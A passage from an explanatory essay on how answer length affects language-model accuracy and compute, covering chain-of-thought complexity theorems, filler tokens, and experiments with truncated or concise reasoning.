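Scalena and colleagues trained their probe on mathematics, and the table shows that it worked poorly on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, where it lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points and shortened the reasoning by 6%. With Qwen3-14B, the probe fired before the boundary in up to 21% of responses on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers caution that cutting off even a few answers too soon may be unacceptable in medicine or law.

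Savings like these require deciding separately for each question when to stop. When Scalena and colleagues instead cut every MATH-500 response at a fixed fraction of its length, accuracy fell from 80% to as low as 57%. Asking for every answer to be brief is more like that fixed cut than like using a probe, because the user can't see which conclusions the model has already reached.

All of these studies use questions with one checkable answer or decision. Scalena and colleagues note that longer, more open-ended tasks may have no commitment boundary, or one that looks quite different.

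## What a short answer saves and what it loses

Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so with a 200-token prompt, the 1,000-token essay on the history of a town takes 1,200 tokens' worth of computing. A 50-token answer would take 250 tokens' worth, so brevity saves about 79% of the computing for a request like this.

In general, cutting an answer from A tokens to B after a prompt of P tokens removes

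(A − B) / (P + A)

of the operations. The table gives this share for three requests. It also gives the reduction in waiting time for a single user of the two-chip system in *How fast can an LLM go?*

| Request | Change in the answer | Operations saved | Waiting time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 200-token prompt | 1,000 tokens to 50 | 79% | 95% |
| Question about a contract, 10,000-token prompt | 300 tokens to 50 | 2% | 74% |
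| Essay after 4,000 tokens of reasoning | 1,000 tokens to 50 | 18% | 19% |

For the contract, a short answer saves almost no operations, but it cuts the user's wait from 3.6 seconds to about 0.9. The last row assumes that the reasoning stays as long as before. Shortening the reasoning would save more but raise the risk of a wrong answer.

### Why a direct answer has only so many steps

In a forward pass, each layer works on the results of the layer below. At layer 20, a position can use what earlier positions had computed by layer 19, but nothing from their higher layers. So if every calculation in a chain needs the result of the one before, the chain can't be much longer than the number of layers, however long the prompt is.

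Written tokens get around this limit. The model computes each token at its last layer and takes it in at the first layer of the next forward pass, so a calculation that reached the last layer in one pass can continue in the next. After T written tokens, the chain of calculations can be roughly T times as long as in a single pass.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up from a written description of every shuffle. Following the shuffles in order takes one step per shuffle. A faster method combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which handles 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of shuffles, while the model's number of layers stays the same.

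### Theorems on written reasoning

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written tokens add. They consider yes-or-no problems and let a transformer write t(n) tokens before it answers a prompt of n tokens. If CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some transformer can then solve for every prompt, they prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²)

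Here TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). The asterisk allows for extra logarithmic factors. The left half means a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing about t tokens. The right half puts an upper limit on what a transformer can compute by writing t tokens.

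| Written tokens, for a prompt of n tokens | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need no more memory than about log n |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

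TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, even if each layer needs more gates as the input grows. The first row of the table comes from earlier research, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place direct answers in this class. No one has proved that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, although most complexity theorists expect it to.

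The left half of Merrill and Sabharwal's result assumes an idealised transformer in which each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. In this transformer, a position sees earlier tokens but not itself, and the normalisation step is slightly more flexible than usual. The right half holds with or without these features. Both halves allow numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

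*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It keeps the number of layers and the precision fixed, and rounds after every operation, as real hardware does. A transformer that answers directly can then solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. For long enough inputs, it can't even determine whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones.

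Writing a few tokens doesn't help with this. A model that writes a number of tokens proportional to log n can still solve only problems in AC⁰. For example, ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 texts, and a wide enough circuit can check all of them at once.

Writing more tokens lets a transformer compute more. Li and colleagues prove that, for a prompt of length n and any polynomial T(n), a transformer that writes T(n) tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T(n) simple gates can, provided the size of its hidden states grows with log n. The proof uses one token per gate. At each step, attention fetches the next gate's two inputs, the feed-forward network works out the gate's output, and the model writes it down. The numbers that mark each position store the circuit's wiring, so the construction needs a different transformer for each prompt length.

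They also trained small transformers on the cup problem. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each shuffle could solve it. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same arrangements without being able to write them down and read them back. This group did worse than the models that wrote the steps, which suggests that the steps help as computation and not only as training data.

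Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that no fixed rate of writing is enough for every problem. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

so a slightly larger budget always brings some new problem within reach. Their proof starts from Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison with Turing machines. If transformers could do no more with t⁹ tokens than with t, Turing machines could do no more in t⁹ steps than in t³, and a classical theorem rules this out. To get from this wide gap to a narrow one, they add meaningless symbols to the prompt, which makes the same budget smaller relative to the prompt's length. If one small increase in the budget added nothing, the next would add nothing either, and so on up to an increase that is known to matter.

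These theorems show that a direct answer is not always as good as a reasoned one, but they are less informative about any particular question. They prove that some transformer can solve a problem, not that training will produce that transformer, and they concern inputs that grow without limit. A 60-layer model may have enough layers to answer a user's question directly.

### How often direct answers are right

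Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested how well 13 recent models do when they have to answer immediately. The two tasks were calculations with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each task had 1,000 problems, and every prompt included ten solved examples. They also ran each test with the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. These numbers are filler tokens, which are the same for every problem and give no information about it.

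| Model | Nested arithmetic: direct | With filler | Multiplication: direct | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
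| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

For the models marked with asterisks, the researchers could not write the beginning of the reply themselves, and they warn that these results may be biased by which replies they could use. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 looks particularly doubtful, since its margin of error implies far fewer than 1,000 answers.

Whether a calculation needs written steps depends on the model. When models answer nested arithmetic problems directly, their accuracy ranges from 11% to nearly perfect. GPT-5.5 hardly seems to need written steps for problems that GPT-5.2, the previous generation from the same company, mostly gets wrong without them.

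Combining facts is also harder than recalling them. *Omanic* (2026) tests the two separately, using questions that need several facts in a row. Even when models answered every component question correctly, their direct answers to the combined question were right only about 60% of the time.

Giving only a short answer can severely reduce accuracy on competition mathematics. In *Broken Chains* (2026), Su, Purushothaman and colleagues told four models to give only the final answer to problems from a Harvard-MIT tournament. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got between 3% and 10% right, and Gemini 3 Flash got 50%.

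### Computing on meaningless tokens

Filler text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, can improve a model's answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without reasoning. Repeating the problem had a similar effect.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied these filler tokens in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One type of question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon. The researchers applied the model's output step to hidden states at the filler positions to see which numbers it ranked highest. The first atomic number typically appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic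 numbers usually still appeared but the sum was missing.

The models also used this information. On questions that required adding a given number to a remembered fact, the researchers copied the stored keys and values of 100 dots from one question's run into a second question's run. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

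The gains were largest on small systems of equations, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, because the model processes it before seeing the question.

This result counts against a strong version of the early result premise. If a model had already done everything it could by the last token of the question, meaningless tokens afterwards should not have helped. But the additional work is limited because filler provides more positions at every layer but not more layers, so it can't extend a chain of calculations the way written results can. In the systems of equations, the intermediate values with filler appeared in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers a single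 task.

Some of the improvement may come from filler changing how the model distributes its attention, rather than from work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from receiving any information from the earlier text, Qwen3-235B still improved in one multiplication setting. Filler can also make answers worse. With some lists of words, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell from about 91% to almost zero because the model abandoned the answer format. In smaller models, *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions from characters such as spaces and full stops, but one kind of padding token greatly lowered most of the models' scores.

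Filler tokens take as many operations to process as the same number of meaningful tokens. But if the software supplies the filler, the model processes it in parallel and the user waits hardly any longer. Baherwani and colleagues point out that this gives developers a reason to train models to do more of their work over filler tokens. So far, written reasoning helps models much more than filler does.

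### Four ways to be brief

A request for a short answer can lead a model to leave out quite different things:

1. It can drop padding, such as greetings, repetition and remarks that the user didn't need.
2. It can shorten its reasoning.
3. It can omit the reasoning and answer directly.
4. It can reason at length and report only the conclusion.

Cutting padding after the conclusion can't make the conclusion worse, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Padding before the conclusion might help. Restating the question before a direct answer gives the model extra token positions for computation, much as Greenblatt did by repeating the problem. I would not keep an opening paragraph for that reason, because the gains from filler vary so much between models.

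A short answer after full reasoning is also about as accurate as a full one. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) took finished reasoning from Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions, left out the visible answer, and checked which option the model then rated highest. It matched the option in the model's own full answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases. In these tests, then, the finished reasoning was almost always enough to recover the model's choice, but that reasoning still had to be written and paid for. The reader also loses the explanation, which may be the only way to notice a mistake.

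Omitting the reasoning is where most of the accuracy goes. Carlon and colleagues cut off Qwen3-14B's reasoning at different points on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, and made the model answer:

| Reasoning allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| No limit | 76.8% |

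Guessing would score about 10%, so the model's direct answers reflect a good deal of knowledge. But at least a quarter of them must differ from the answers it reaches after full reasoning. The readout premise fails for those questions, because the right answer was not available to read out before the reasoning.

The content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. When Carlon and colleagues replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points. Replacing it with random tokens lowered accuracy less, presumably because random tokens don't support the answer to another question.

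Shortening the reasoning falls between these cases, and its effect depends on whether the model writes the same steps in fewer words or skips a check that would have caught an error.

### Asking for shorter reasoning

Carlon and colleagues ran the same questions with and without various instructions to be concise. The best instruction was to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early. It cut the median length of Qwen3-14B's reasoning on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 tokens to 679.

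The researchers then stopped every run at 512 tokens and took the best available answer. With the instruction, 63.5% of answers were correct, compared with 59.7% without it. Much of the gain came from runs that had finished, since the share that were both finished and correct rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But among pairs in which neither run had finished, the concise runs were still ahead by 2.7 points, apparently because the model got to the useful part of the work sooner. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the advantage shrank to one point, which could be chance.

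Telling the model its token limit and asking it to be concise worked less well. This shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, with small and inconsistent effects on accuracy at any given cut-off. The size of the limit made little difference. When the stated limit rose from 512 tokens to 16,384, median reasoning on graduate-level science questions increased only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

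At the end of the prompt, though, a probe of the model's activations could identify with at least 90% accuracy which limit the researchers had announced. Once the reasoning began, the probe mostly did no better than chance. This is another case where a model has information about the length of its coming text but makes little use of it.

Developers can also train a model to reason for less time. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings, which come from training and don't specify a number of tokens. Carlon and colleagues let each model finish at low or medium effort, then cut its high-effort reasoning on the same question to the same length. The lower settings scored 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points higher than the cut reasoning.

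With a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the lower setting's advantage came from questions on which it had finished and high effort had not. When neither had finished, the difference was small and did not consistently favor either setting. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that shorter reasoning is better. High effort could be more accurate if allowed to finish, so the lower settings are better mainly when there is a deadline.

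Lower effort also came with more misplaced confidence. In 21% to 36% of the finished low- and medium-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand. The share was at most 12% for high-effort reasoning cut off at the same point. A user who sees only a one-line answer can't tell whether it is one of these cases.

Cutting reasoning off is riskier than asking the model to be concise, because the model can't adapt to a limit it hasn't been given. Su and colleagues report that a cutoff can even give worse results than no reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when they cut its reasoning off at half the usual length, compared with 53% when they told it to give only the answer. Grok 4.1 still solved 83% with its reasoning cut off at a tenth of the usual length.

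I doubt that partial reasoning misled DeepSeek as much as these figures suggest. Su and colleagues describe a token limit but no step that makes the model answer when it reaches that limit, so some of the failures may be replies that stopped before giving an answer. When Carlon and colleagues forced an answer, 512 tokens of interrupted reasoning gave clearly better results than none. The direct condition is also questionable, because only the instructions prevented the models from reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash still solved 67% in that condition when limited to a tenth of its usual length. An AIME answer is a number of at most three digits, so a reply containing only the answer could not be shortened that much and still be correct. The replies probably contained more than the answer.

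### Why long reasoning can look worse than it is

Many comparisons of short and long reasoning are misleading because models reason longer about harder questions. For example, a model might write 500 tokens on each of 80 easy questions and get 95% right, and write 5,000 tokens on each of 20 hard questions and get half right. Its short reasoning would be right almost twice as often as its long reasoning.

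Now suppose someone limits the model to 500 tokens, so it gets only a quarter of the hard questions right. The total falls from 86 correct answers to 81. The long reasoning had the lower score because the questions were hard, even though it helped the model answer them.

The results from Carlon and colleagues show the same selection. After 8,192 tokens on the graduate-level science questions, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs and 9.1% of gpt-oss-20b's were still going. Accuracy measured only on the runs that reach each limit is flat or uneven, because the questions left at each higher limit are harder, but accuracy over all questions rises with the limit.

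So a fair test has to compare different lengths on the same questions, as the experiment with the concise instruction did. Even then, longer reasoning isn't always worth the extra computation. Carlon and colleagues took reasoning by Qwen models that pointed to a wrong answer. When they made the model answer at once, it gave the right answer in 20% to 30% of cases. When they let it reason on for a long time, it gave the right answer in 27% to 38% of cases and kept its original wrong answer in 36% to 56%.

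### The three requests

"Canberra" is enough to answer a question about the capital of Australia, but if the question asks for the last letter of the capital, the model must find the city and then its spelling. Brauer and colleagues report that on questions of this kind, including ones about Indian states and chemical elements, DeepSeek V3 was right 61% of the time when it answered directly, and Kimi K2 was right 69% of the time. Writing the city's name first would take only a few tokens.

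A short reply can also mislead if the question contains an error. If a user asks when Sydney became the capital of Australia and demands a single date, a model that gives only a date can't explain that Sydney isn't the capital.

The question about 391 is less clear-cut, because the theorems don't show that answering it takes written steps. They apply to numbers of any length, but a number below 400 can be tested for primality using only the eight primes from 2 to 19. None of these divisions depends on the result of another, so a model could in principle do them in parallel in a few layers. For numbers of any length, computers can test primality in polynomial time, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's result, some transformer can do it with enough written tokens. No one knows whether a fixed number of layers would be enough without those tokens.

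In practice, a model may not have learned to do the divisions in parallel, and a reader can't tell from a bare "no" whether it did them, because "no" is a good guess for an odd number of this size. A better short answer is "391 = 17 × 23, so no". It takes only a few more tokens, the reader can check it, and the model writes the factors before the verdict, when they can still affect it.

This works only because 391 has factors. For 397, which is prime, a similar check would have to list eight failed divisions. The two questions look equally hard and both have one-word answers, but a careful answer to the second needs more text.

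A thousand-word essay on the history of a town can describe the founding, the mill, the fire and the railway in turn, and the model can decide what to write about each when it gets there. A good single paragraph has to leave most of this out. If the town declined because the mill never reopened after the fire, the paragraph should probably be about that, and the model needs to have made the connection before it writes the first sentence. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is consistent with this, since removing the strongest word directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 harmed summaries much more than ordinary text.

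A model can do this preparation by first writing a long version as hidden reasoning. With a 200-token prompt, a 1,000-token draft and an 80-token paragraph, it processes 1,280 tokens, compared with 1,200 for the essay alone. Writing the paragraph directly takes only 280 tokens, 77% fewer than the essay, but the paragraph may list only the first few things that come up in any town's history.
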